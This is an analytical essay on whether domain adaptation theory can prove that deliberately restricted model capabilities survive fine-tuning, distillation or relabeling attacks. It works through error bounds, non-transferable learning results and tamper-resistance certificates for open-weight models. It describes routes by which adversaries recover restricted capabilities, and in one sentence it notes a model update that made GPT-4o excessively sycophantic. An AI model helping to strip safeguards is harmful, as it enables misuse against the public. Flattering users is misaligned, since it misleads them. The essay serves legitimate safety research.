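# Can domain adaptation theory bound how well capability restrictions resist transfer?

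## What would it mean to prove that a capability restriction lasts?

Domain adaptation theory is the part of statistical learning theory that deals with models used on data unlike their training data. Its main results bound a model's error rate on a new kind of data by its error rate on the old kind plus some measure of how different the two kinds are. Researchers developed these results to help abilities carry over to new data. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a typical example, a spam filter trained on one group's email that has to work for a new user.

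To restrict a capability, a developer deliberately makes a model bad at one kind of task while keeping it good at the rest, and hopes that the weakness survives once other people have the model. If theory can bound how well an ability transfers, it might also bound how badly. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which lists the conditions such a defense should meet, recommends defenses with theoretical guarantees, such as bounds on the number of samples needed to undo them, and cites Ben-David and colleagues for a framework. Whether the framework can provide such guarantees depends on what exactly one wants to prove.

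### A classifier that fails on purpose

Suppose a model sorts pictures into ten equally common kinds of object, and it mislabels about 5% of photographs and 5% of line drawings. The developer wants to release a version that works only on photographs. After further training, this restricted model still mislabels 5% of photographs, but it mislabels 90% of drawings, the error rate of random guessing among ten options. Photographs are its source domain, where it should do well, and drawings are its target domain, where it should do badly.

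The figures are hypothetical, but real results are similar. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) compares five methods of non-transferable learning (NTL), the family of training methods that produces such models, on two image collections, CIFAR and STL. An ordinary model correctly labeled 88.2% of source images and 65.7% of target images. Four of the five restricted models kept source accuracy between roughly 84% and 87%, while their target accuracy fell to 10 or 11%.

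Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a pair: a probability distribution D over inputs, and a labeling function f that gives the correct label for each input. So two domains can differ because the inputs look different, as photographs and drawings do, or because the same input calls for a different answer. A hypothesis h is a function from inputs to labels, which is to say a model considered only by the answers it gives. The hypothesis class is the set of all functions that a given kind of model can represent. The source error of h is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn at random from the source distribution,

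ε_S(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f_S(x)], with x drawn from D_S,

and the target error ε_T(h) is the same thing with D_T and f_T. For the restricted model above, ε_S = 0.05 and ε_T = 0.90.

Ben-David and colleagues work with two labels, which wouldn't suit the example because reversing the answers of a yes-or-no classifier that is wrong 90% of the time cuts its error rate to 10%. *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (2019) extends the setting to k labels. The model gives each label a confidence score, and the error rate is still the chance of a wrong label. With ten labels, a 90% error rate can reflect ignorance, though it doesn't have to.

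A network's lower layers turn an input into a list of features, called the representation, and a final layer, the head, turns those features into an answer. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), the representation is a map g from the input space to a feature space, so the whole model is the head applied to g(x). A restricted model may fail on drawings because its features no longer separate a drawn cat from a drawn truck, or because the head doesn't use features that still separate them. The error could be 90% in both cases. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *Non-Transferable Learning*, saw that the second case is dangerous because a few labeled target samples can easily restore performance if training changes the head and leaves the representation mostly unchanged.

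### The static claim and the durable claim

"This model can't do that" can mean two different things. The static claim is that the released model fails on the target domain. The durable claim is that every model an adversary can make from it with few resources also fails there.

The static claim is easy to check without domain adaptation theory, at least when the tester has labeled examples. Testing the classifier on 10,000 randomly chosen drawings would measure its 90% error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

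For the durable claim, write h₀ for the released model and R(h₀, B) for the set of all models that an adversary can make from it at a cost of at most B. The claim is then

ε_T(h) ≥ c for every h in R(h₀, B),

where c is the error rate above which the developer considers the model harmless. With B = 0, and no free modifications, this collapses back into the static claim. With any serious budget it covers an enormous set of models, nearly all of which nobody will ever build or test.

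*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* separates the two claims in the same way. Its resistance condition assumes that the model already performs poorly on the harmful task, and concerns whether training can change that. Strong resistance means no number of training steps pushes the model past a harmfulness threshold set by the defender. Weak resistance means passing the threshold takes more steps than the attacker can run.

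For open models, strong resistance seems unattainable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them sufficiently onerous. Someone who can afford to train a new classifier on drawings has no use for the restricted one, so a restriction can never make the capability cost more than training from scratch. That leaves the weak version, whose usefulness depends on what B measures. The same paper points out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a theorem that measures B in training steps could be correct and still describe a restriction that costs very little to remove.

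Two groups would like such theorems. One is companies that treat an expensive model as intellectual property. Wang and colleagues proposed their method partly to prove ownership, by making a model fail on inputs that carry a hidden mark, and partly for what they call applicability authorization, which limits the data a model works on rather than who may use it. Their example is a recommendation system that a company trains on adults' data and does not want teenagers to use.

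The other group consists of developers who release open weights, which anyone can download. The durable claim matters most for them because users can switch off any external filter and the developer cannot recall copies. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) reports that no existing method for resisting harmful training had theoretical guarantees, and aims to provide some.

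### Three routes to recovery

Recovery means that target performance returns after someone modifies or copies the restricted model. An adversary can achieve this in three ways, which differ in what the adversary needs to have.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the released model. With open weights, the adversary has the parameters and the architecture and can choose the training objective. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the realistic threat as an attacker who controls the fine-tuning settings and has a certain training budget. The adversary has less control over a closed model, which a customer pays to fine-tune through the developer's interface without ever seeing the weights.

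The adversary also needs data, and Hong and colleagues sort attackers by which data they have. The first kind has some labeled target examples, which in the running example are drawings with the correct answers attached. The second has drawings without answers. The third has only source data, which here means photographs. All three kinds of attacker recovered at least part of the lost performance in Hong and colleagues' tests.

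Distillation needs only a model's outputs. The adversary sends inputs to the restricted model, records its answers, and trains a different model, the student, to imitate them. The original weights never change, so a safeguard that makes those weights hard to train does not prevent distillation. If the student is trained only on answers about photographs, its training data contains no examples of the failure, and it might handle drawings well, as the ordinary classifier in the example does. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues exclude attackers with the budget to distill from their threat model. Casper and colleagues list distillation among the threats that researchers have not yet studied adversarially against tamper-resistant training.

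An adversary can relabel in two ways. One is to label unlabeled drawings and train on the result, which turns the problem into fine-tuning plus the work of labeling. The other is to leave the model alone and translate its answers by a fixed rule. How well translation works depends on how the model is wrong. Suppose one restricted model answers "cat" to every drawing. Its target error is 0.90, and no rule can lower it, because the answer is always the same. Suppose another gives the right label for 10% of drawings and the next label on the list for the other 90%. Its target error is also 0.90, but shifting every answer back by one place lowers it to 0.10. One of the methods that Hong and colleagues survey does train the model toward the correct label plus one.

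A claim that a restriction lasts therefore has to specify which ways of recovering the capability it covers. A theorem about fine-tuning could hold for the second of these models with an excellent constant, and a user with a lookup table would still get nine in ten drawings right.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

An upper bound on error guarantees that the error is no larger than some number, and a lower bound guarantees that it is no smaller. Someone deploying the spam filter wants an upper bound. The classical inequality gives one by capping target error at the sum of the source error, a term for the distance between the domains, and a term for how well any single hypothesis can do on both.

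A developer who restricts a model needs the reverse. The durable claim requires a number that target error cannot fall below for any model in R(h₀, B), and a cap doesn't provide one. If the cap for the drawing classifier is 0.95, the true target error could be 0.90 or 0.05. Pushing the two domains further apart raises the cap, and a cap above 1 excludes nothing, but a higher cap doesn't show that the classifier will do badly on the target.

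The same claim has an equivalent form in terms of cost: no adversary reaches a target error below c without spending more than B. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make a version of this precise for fine-tuning. They use the loss, the graded penalty that training reduces, in place of the error rate. The hitting time of an attack is the number of training updates it needs to bring the loss on the target data down to a chosen level. A certificate is a bound, computed from some property of the released model, that satisfies

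certificate ≤ hitting time of the fastest attack in a specified family.

The bound must hold for every attack in the family and every release in the class it describes. If the released model starts above the chosen loss, every attack needs at least one update, so a certificate is informative only when it exceeds one update.

Whether a bound is upper or lower matters here as much as it does for error. A theorem that 500 updates suffice to recover the capability gives an upper bound on the number of updates an attacker needs, which favors the attacker. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove a result of this type and note that it does not certify resistance.

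Experiments have the same asymmetry. A successful attack shows that recovering the capability takes no more resources than that attack used, while a failed attack shows only that one attack failed. For their benchmark, Hong and colleagues tried four standard variants of fine-tuning on labeled target data on a restricted model with 9.9% target accuracy. Three left target accuracy at about 10%, but the fourth raised it to 53.3%, not so far from the ordinary model's 65.7%. A tester who had stopped after those three would have wrongly concluded that the restriction resisted fine-tuning.

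Something similar seems to happen across the field. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial fine-tuning examples, while by their reading the best resistance confirmed by other teams' attacks is several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, so the gap is hard to measure, but independent testing has repeatedly broken defenses that looked strong in their own papers.

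Developers can attack their own models before release. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of o3, one of the company's closed models. This is useful evidence for a release decision, and probably better than any theorem then available. But it gives only a lower bound on what an adversary can achieve with the weights, and proving that a restriction lasts requires an upper bound that also covers the attacks OpenAI did not try.

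## What do the classical bounds say about error in a new domain?

The classical cap on target error has a proof of three short steps, and the proof shows fairly clearly what the cap can and can't do. For every hypothesis h in the class H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d/2 + λ*.

The number d is the HΔH-divergence, a distance between the two domains that ranges from 0 to 2. The ideal joint error λ* is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single hypothesis in the class achieves. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) proved a first version of the bound, with a simpler distance and one labeling rule for both domains. The 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues gives the version above, which lets the correct labels differ between domains.

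### The proof, with numbers

Write ε_S(h, h′) for the probability that two hypotheses give different answers to a random source input, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same probability on the target. Neither involves the correct labels. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates,

d = 2 · max |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|,

where the maximum (strictly, the supremum) runs over all pairs h, h′ in H. The ideal joint hypothesis h* is the one whose source and target errors add up to λ*.

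In the picture example, the ordinary classifier mislabels 5% of photographs and 5% of drawings. If that is the lowest combined error of any classifier in the class, then this classifier is h* and λ* = 0.10. The restricted model, h, also mislabels 5% of photographs, and we assume that d = 1.6.

The proof starts with the drawings. Wherever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two give different answers, so

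ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).

This is the triangle inequality, with h* as a stop on the way from h to the truth. Next, the definition of d allows a swap of domains. The two models' disagreement on drawings exceeds their disagreement on photographs by at most d/2:

ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + d/2.

The triangle inequality then applies a second time, now to photographs. If h and h* give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so

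ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Together, the three lines bound h's error in the new domain by ε_S(h) + d/2 + λ*, where λ* is the sum of the two errors of h*. In the example, h and h* disagree on at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 of photographs, and therefore on at most 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 of drawings, so h mislabels at most 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95 of drawings. Its true error is 0.90, so the bound is close. The original proof is for two labels, but it also works for ten, because each step needs only the fact that two different answers can't both be right.

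The bound holds for every hypothesis in the class because d already allows for the worst pair of hypotheses. As long as the architecture stays the same, it applies whether h came from ordinary training, a developer's deliberate restriction or an attacker's fine-tuning. A claim about durability has to cover all three. But the cap barely depends on the model, because only ε_S(h) changes from one hypothesis to another. The ordinary classifier has the same source error as the restricted one, so its cap is also 0.95, although it mislabels only 5% of drawings.

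A better proof couldn't lower that cap much while keeping the same three terms, because the inequality must also hold for the restricted model, which belongs to the class. That gives 0.90 ≤ 0.05 + d/2 + 0.10, so d is at least 1.5. Any class that contains both a model that does well in both domains and a model that does well in only one must have a large divergence between the domains. A successful restriction is therefore evidence that the cap is loose for the unrestricted model.

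### What the divergence and the joint error stand for

Total variation, a more familiar distance, is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound with it but then replace it, because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions and because it counts differences that are irrelevant to the hypotheses in the class. The HΔH-divergence, d, is never larger than total variation, and it can be 0 when total variation is at its maximum of 2. This happens, for example, if two collections of photographs differ only in a faint pixel pattern that doesn't affect any hypothesis's output. Any two hypotheses then disagree equally often on both collections, and a classifier trained on one will do just as well on the other.

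The divergence d therefore depends on the hypothesis class as well as the data. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a source sample and a target sample that overlap heavily. A linear classifier can't tell them apart, but a nonlinear one separates them fairly well, so the divergence is small for the linear class and much larger for the nonlinear one. Neural networks are about as rich a class as anyone uses, so d has less of an advantage over total variation when it is computed for them.

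The joint error λ* covers everything that d leaves out, since d doesn't depend on the correct labels. It can be large because the class is too weak to handle both domains, or because the correct answers differ between domains. Suppose two users receive exactly the same mix of email but disagree about which label, spam or not spam, 30% of the messages should get. Then d = 0, and every filter that uses only the message is wrong for one of the users on each disputed message. So λ* is at least 0.30, however powerful the class.

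Someone adapting a model usually can't find out how large λ* is. Ben-David and colleagues point out that estimating it requires labeled target data, and that anyone with enough of that data wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they judge λ* small enough to ignore. *Euclid's Gift* (2025) applies the bound to vision-language models that learn spatial reasoning from geometry problems. It also drops λ*, but with less evidence, on the expectation that continued scaling will yield a hypothesis with negligible error on both geometry and spatial reasoning. This may well be right, but without λ* the bound is valid only if that forecast holds.

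A developer who restricts a capability is better placed to bound λ*, because they probably have labeled target examples from testing the restriction. They can add the source and target errors of the model from before the restriction, and the sum is an upper limit on λ*. For the picture classifier, it is 0.10. A small λ* is not entirely good for the developer, though, because it means that some model in the class does both tasks well, and an adversary would like to recover that model.

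### Other distances

Later authors kept the shape of the inequality and changed the distance. Discrepancy distance keeps the search over pairs of hypotheses but allows losses other than right-or-wrong, so it covers the prediction of numbers as well as labels. Wasserstein distance is the least average distance by which one would have to move source inputs to turn their distribution into the target's. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the quantity that non-transferable learning enlarges, compares the average features of the two domains under a chosen kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, give the MMD version as

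ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2·MMD + C.

Wasserstein distance and MMD have a large practical advantage because they can be computed from two samples without searching through pairs of networks. However, their bounds require the loss to vary smoothly enough with the input or the features. They also don't solve the label problem, because the constant C still includes λ*, the best error achievable on both domains, along with the complexity of the class.

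*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) tabulates 25 published bounds of this family. Twenty-two contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, even when each input has the same correct label in both domains and every target input could also occur in the source. None of the 25 papers had computed the value of its whole bound.

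Another way to tighten the bound is to consider fewer hypotheses. In *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) consider only hypotheses that are nearly optimal on the source, and compare their errors using labels from both domains. They prove that the resulting bound is tighter than the one with HΔH-divergence, and they show how much tighter in an example. The inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and the correct label depends only on the sign. Negative numbers make up 10% of inputs in the source and 90% in the target. The hypotheses are thresholds, which give one label below some cutoff and the other above it.

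The threshold at zero makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ* = 0. But the thresholds at −1 and 0 disagree on exactly the negative inputs, which make up 10% of the source and 90% of the target, so d = 1.6. The classical bound therefore guarantees only that a perfect classifier's target error is at most 0.80. The bound is no longer so loose if we consider only thresholds near zero, because these err on few inputs in either domain. The two domains are far apart by any standard measure, yet a good source classifier transfers almost perfectly. Distance between domains therefore need not make a capability hard to transfer, though this example doesn't settle whether a different inequality could bound target error from below.

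### Can anyone measure these terms for a neural network?

The usual way to estimate divergence is to train a classifier to tell the domains apart. Label every source input 0 and every target input 1, using equal numbers of each, and train a model to predict which is which. If the best such classifier has error rate e, the estimated divergence is

2(1 − 2e).

A classifier that only guesses which domain an example came from has e = 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0, while one that separates the domains perfectly gives the maximum of 2. The method needs no task labels.

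In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues estimated the divergence between domains for a part-of-speech tagger, with Wall Street Journal text as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. With the raw features, about three million yes-or-no properties of a word and its context, the estimate was 1.796, which corresponds to a domain classifier that errs about 5% of the time. A bound that adds half of this estimate, 0.90, to the source error allows almost any error rate on the abstracts, where the tagger's actual error was 25.3%. A low divergence helps only when source error stays low too. Projecting the features at random onto 200 dimensions cut the estimate to 0.223 but raised the tagging error to 56.1%, because the projection lost much of what the tagger needed. A representation built to match words across the two domains had almost the same divergence, 0.211, and an error of 21.6%.

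These estimates can also make the domains look closer than they are. The formula requires the best domain classifier in the class, which is computationally intractable to find even for linear classifiers, so training may produce a worse one. Ben-David and colleagues say that their estimate is a lower bound on the divergence, but a valid upper bound on target error needs an upper bound on the divergence. Breitholtz and Johansson make the same observation about every distance that involves a search over hypotheses. A domain classifier may therefore do poorly because the domains are close or because training failed to find a better classifier.

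For a restricted capability, the ambiguity often won't matter because the domain classifier will do very well. If a network tells photographs from drawings with 4% error, the estimated divergence is 1.84. Adding half of that to a source error of 0.05 and a λ* of 0.10 gives an upper bound of 1.07 on the target error, which is useless because error can't exceed 1. The true divergence can only be higher than the estimate, which would loosen the bound further.

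A further difficulty comes from finite samples. A network large enough to memorize two samples can separate them even if both came from the same distribution, so the theorem has to add a correction for the richness of the class:

4 · √[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m].

Here m is the number of unlabeled inputs from each domain, δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The review classifiers in the 2010 paper were linear, with V = 1,601, and each domain had at least 5,000 unlabeled reviews. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 9.7, although the error being bounded can't exceed 1. Reducing the correction to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews per domain. Ben-David and colleagues knew this. They left out the correction and compared the shape of the remaining formula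 with measured error as they varied the training mix of source and target reviews. The shapes agreed well, which is reasonable support for using the theory to guide design, but not for treating it as a guarantee. For neural networks, V grows faster than the number of parameters.

Breitholtz and Johansson tested how much better statistical methods can tighten such bounds. They computed four bounds on two image tasks, handwritten digits and chest X-rays, with data arranged to meet the assumptions most favorable to the bounds. All four bounds initially came out above 1. They then used a technique that splits the source data, trains briefly on one part, and penalizes only how far later training moves the weights from there. This brought some of the bounds well below 1. The tightest one that doesn't depend on target labels reweights each source example by how much more common it is in the target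 domain. The guarantee applies to a network drawn at random from a small region around the trained weights, not to the trained network itself.

That is real progress, but it applies poorly to restricted capabilities. Reweighting works only if every target input could also occur in the source, and in these experiments no input was more than about 11 times as common in the target as in the source. Developers generally choose a restricted domain because it is distinct from the permitted one. If the source contains photographs but no drawings, reweighting the photographs cannot make up for the missing drawings.

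### Bounding one model instead of all of them

Much of the looseness comes from covering every pair of hypotheses, and most users care about a single trained model. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, fix that model, h, and search only for a critic h′, a second model that agrees with h on the source as much as possible and disagrees with it on the target as much as possible. Their bound is

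ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + max [ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)],

plus a small correction for sample size. There is no λ*. In its place is an assumption that the critic's disagreement gap is at least as large as the gap that the true labels would produce. In support, Rosenfeld and Garg argue that real shifts aren't adversarial: nobody picked the target labels to make h fail.

The results are much better than the classical bound's. On 11 image datasets, for models trained without a method that deliberately makes the domains harder to tell apart, the most cautious version of the bound held in every case tested. A tighter version held in 98.9% of cases and differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. Four standard ways of estimating error without labels were closer on average, but the true error exceeded their estimates in at least 70% of cases.

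Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in how the critic is trained. A count of differing answers has no useful gradient, so training maximizes a smooth substitute for disagreement. They prove that with more than two labels, the existing substitutes can be optimized perfectly and still miss the critic with the largest gap. If the gap is underestimated, the bound looks tight but is false. Their replacement found the larger gap in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. When they altered half of the target images to widen the distance between the bound and the true error, the replacement gave the highest estimate every time. However, both the old and new versions failed more often than they should at the strictest confidence levels.

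A restricted model is deliberately built to fail in the new domain, so the argument that nobody arranged for h to fail doesn't apply. The bound might still hold, because non-transferable learning tends to push the features of the two domains apart. A critic could then easily agree with h on one domain and disagree with it on the other, which would make the upper bound on error high and probably correct. But that bound would cover only the released model. Fine-tuning changes h, so someone would have to train a new critic against it. This is the only version of the theory that gives usable numbers for deep networks, but it no longer covers every hypothesis, and it bears only on the static claim, which doesn't require such a theory.

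### From labels to open-ended text

The capabilities that developers most want to restrict in language models consist of writing text, and the proof doesn't hold for text generation. Its second use of the triangle inequality assumes that if two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, but two different explanations of how to synthesize a compound can both be right. Disagreement is also uninformative, because two models rarely write the same paragraph word for word in any domain, so the disagreement rates in both domains are near 1 and the gap between them is near 0.

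If we treat each next word as a label, the logic applies again at the level of single words. But a guarantee about wrong words is far from a guarantee about useless answers. A recipe can match a reference text almost everywhere and fail because one temperature is wrong, or it can differ from the text throughout and still work.

Even in classification, the labels may change between tasks. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (Mehra, Zhang and Hamm, 2023) notes that the classical results don't cover this case and proves a bound that does. It compares the target task with a reference task, such as ImageNet classification, because the data used to pre-train large models is usually unknown. The upper bound on target loss is the sum of the reference loss, a term for how poorly the reference labels determine the target labels, and a Wasserstein distance between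 the features. In experiments on image and language classification with pre-trained encoders, the bound was close to the measured loss. Target loss here is the loss of a new head trained on the target task, so a low bound guarantees that the capability is easy to obtain.

Work on language models since then has mostly substituted distances that are easy to compute. *HySim-LLM* (2025) uses distances between text embeddings, the vectors in which a model encodes meaning, in a bound for fine-tuned models. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) bounds the error of a model fine-tuned on several domains at once. It assumes that the loss changes smoothly and measures the distance between two domains by their token frequencies. Token frequencies seem a poor guide to whether a capability is dangerous, since harmless and harmful chemistry questions can use nearly the same vocabulary. *Using Large Language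 Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) has a cleaner result for a narrower problem, in which the model estimates people's average numerical response under each of several conditions. Moving to a new population increases the error by at most the largest squared MMD between the two populations' responses. The error here is the squared error of a number, which is better defined than the error of an essay.

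*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) concludes that existing domain adaptation theory is insufficient for analyzing the error of pre-trained models. The theory generally assumes plentiful source data and a little target data, but people who work with a pre-trained model typically have no access to its training data. Practical measures of transferability don't solve this problem either. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that no single measure is reliable across settings, and cite a comparison over hundreds of thousands of transfer scenarios in which small changes to the setup changed which measure performed best. To certify a restriction with one of these measures, a developer would have to show that the measure stays accurate for models that adversaries have not yet trained.

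## Can these bounds show that a restricted model will fail?

An upper bound on error can't rule out success, but researchers have used the classical one to argue that restricted models will fail. Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, trained a language model to do well on one genre of text and badly on another, without using any labels from the second genre. Their training pushes the features of the two genres apart while it keeps source error low. To explain why this should work, they cite the inequality

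ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d/2 + λ*

and reason that a larger d makes the right-hand side larger. They believe that this "much looser upper bound" may lead to a significant increase in target error.

Zeng and Lu word this as a hypothesis, and accuracy on the target genre did fall almost to chance, as predicted. But a loose bound doesn't imply a large error. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) say so directly in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, writing that "a large upper bound does not guarantee failure." *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, says only that the bound is loose when a classifier can easily tell the domains apart.

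### A flag that the head ignores

The argument needs a small repair before anyone can test it. Training changes the network but not the texts, so it can enlarge the divergence between the features of the two sets of inputs, but not between the inputs themselves. The bound also holds for features if we fix the representation g and let the hypothesis class contain every possible head on g. But λ* is then the lowest combined error of any head on those features, so it can change whenever g does, although Zeng and Lu treat it as a constant.

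Suppose a yes-or-no picture classifier has a source error of 0.05 and a true target error of 0.05, with d = 0.2 and λ* = 0.05 on its features. The cap on its target error is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.20. If d rises tenfold, to its maximum of 2, the cap becomes 0.05 + 1.00 + 0.05 = 1.10. Zeng and Lu also measured a roughly tenfold increase, using MMD in place of d.

The true error need not change. Any network that can tell photographs from drawings can add one feature, a flag that is 0 for every photograph and 1 for every drawing. If the head gives the flag a weight of zero and keeps its other weights, every answer stays the same, so the target error is still 0.05.

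But the divergence is now 2, the largest possible value, because two of the available heads never disagree on photographs and always disagree on drawings. One answers "yes" exactly when the flag is 1, and the other always answers "no." λ* can't have risen, because all the old heads are still available. If it is still 0.05, the cap is 1.10 for a classifier that gets 95% of drawings right.

The flag also satisfies the two measures of separation that Zeng and Lu train on. One is the success of a domain classifier, which can use the flag to identify the domain without error. The other is MMD, with a kernel that scores two feature vectors as 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity across the two. A large flag makes the last term approach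 zero. Shrinking all the other features, and scaling up the head's weights to compensate, makes the first two terms approach 1 without changing any answer. The squared MMD then approaches 2, its maximum. A model could therefore score almost perfectly on every part of this training objective without getting any worse on the target.

The real models failed because the source loss determines what the head does only with source features. Once training has moved the target features elsewhere, nothing in the objective determines the head's answers there, and they will often be bad. Zeng and Lu report that their trained model tends to give every target input the same label. They also acknowledge that there is "no guarantee" of worse accuracy, since the model would get every target example right if they all happened to have that label. The lack of a guarantee seems unavoidable for a method that never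 sees target labels. Whether such a model fails depends on which solution training finds, so failure has to be measured rather than deduced from the bound.

### Features that separate the domains and still transfer

Ordinary training can produce something much like the flag. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, studied contrastive pre-training, in which a network learns without labels to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar features to different images. They pre-trained on images from both domains, then fine-tuned on labeled source images alone. They compared this with domain-adversarial training, which tries to lower the bound by making the domains hard to tell apart.

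On DomainNet, a benchmark that includes photographs and sketches, a classifier could identify the domain with 8% error from the contrastive features and 14% error from the adversarial ones. The formula 2(1 − 2e), where e is the classifier's error, gives estimated divergences of about 1.70 and 1.45. Yet average target accuracy was almost the same, at 44.9% for contrastive and 45.8% for adversarial features. On Living-17, a benchmark derived from ImageNet, the contrastive features again separated the domains better, and their target accuracy was higher, at 75.1% against 71.3%.

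Shen and colleagues looked for the reason in the features. They trained some linear classifiers to predict an image's class and others to predict its domain, then compared the directions the two kinds relied on. The cosine similarity between them was below 0.02, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Class classifiers trained separately on the source and on the target had a similarity of 0.19 on DomainNet and 0.40 on Living-17. So domain information lies mostly along directions that the class classifiers barely use.

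They also work out a small case exactly, using four images: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photograph. Only the sketches have labels. What the network learns depends on how likely the random alterations are to make one image match another. If an altered clock photograph is more likely to match a clock sketch than a butterfly sketch, one feature encodes the domain and another encodes the class, and a head trained on the sketches labels both photographs correctly. If the butterfly sketch is the more likely match, the class feature can change sign between the domains, and the same procedure then gives a head that labels both photographs wrongly. Sketches and photographs are perfectly separable in both cases, so d is at its maximum of 2 even though the target error can be 0 or 1.

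An older example comes from product reviews, a standard test of adaptation. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) reports that features from a type of autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, made the kinds of product easier to tell apart than the original word counts did. The features also raised a linear classifier's accuracy on reviews of an unfamiliar kind of product from 76.0% to 80.2%, averaged over twelve pairs of domains. This is consistent with the theory because an upper bound can rise while the error falls, although the paper says the result "seems to contradict the theory." Distance and error are still related. Domain-adversarial training on top of the autoencoder features lowered the distance between domains, and the resulting network was about one percentage point more accurate than an ordinary one on the same features.

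In some settings, the divergence closely tracks error. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found a correlation above 0.9 between the estimated divergence and the actual generalization error across training and test domains with various mismatches. A developer could reasonably use such a correlation to guess which target domains will be easy to restrict. The correlation is much weaker evidence once the developer trains a model to raise the divergence, because training may raise it without changing the error, as the flag does.

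Distance between the raw inputs is no better a guide, as the threshold classifiers showed earlier. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, give an example in which the source and target are clusters of points in a plane that don't overlap. Projecting the points onto one axis puts each target cluster on top of the source cluster with the same label, while projecting onto the other axis ruins accuracy on the source. A learner with only labeled source data can therefore rule out the bad projection and classify the target correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call analyses based on distance overly pessimistic in such cases, so a developer who relied on them would overestimate how well a restriction resists transfer.

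### The classical proof in reverse

A guarantee of failure needs a lower bound, and the classical proof contains one. Neither d nor λ* depends on which domain we call the source. Swapping the two domains in the inequality gives

ε_S(h) ≤ ε_T(h) + d/2 + λ*,

and moving two terms across gives

ε_T(h) ≥ ε_S(h) − d/2 − λ*.

This inequality holds for every hypothesis in the class, as a guarantee of lasting restriction must. But its lower bound on target error can't exceed the source error, which a good restricted model keeps low. With ε_S = 0.05, d = 0.2 and λ* = 0.05, the bound is −0.10, which is uninformative because error can't be negative. Even if d and λ* were both zero, the bound would be only 0.05. The inequality can therefore show that a model does about as badly on the target as on the source, but it can't show that the model does worse on the target.

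Together, the two directions limit the gap between the errors:

|ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| ≤ d/2 + λ*.

Zeng and Lu's reasoning is partly right here. As with the picture classifier earlier, if some head on the features does well on both domains, another head can fail on the target alone only when the divergence is large. Separation is then necessary for this kind of failure, but the flag shows that it isn't sufficient.

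The definition of λ* contains another lower bound. Since λ* is the smallest possible sum of the two errors, every hypothesis satisfies

ε_T(h) ≥ λ* − ε_S(h).

If λ* is large, a model that is good on the source must therefore be bad on the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar point from the adapter's side, that matching the two input distributions can't make the target error small if the best shared classifier is bad.

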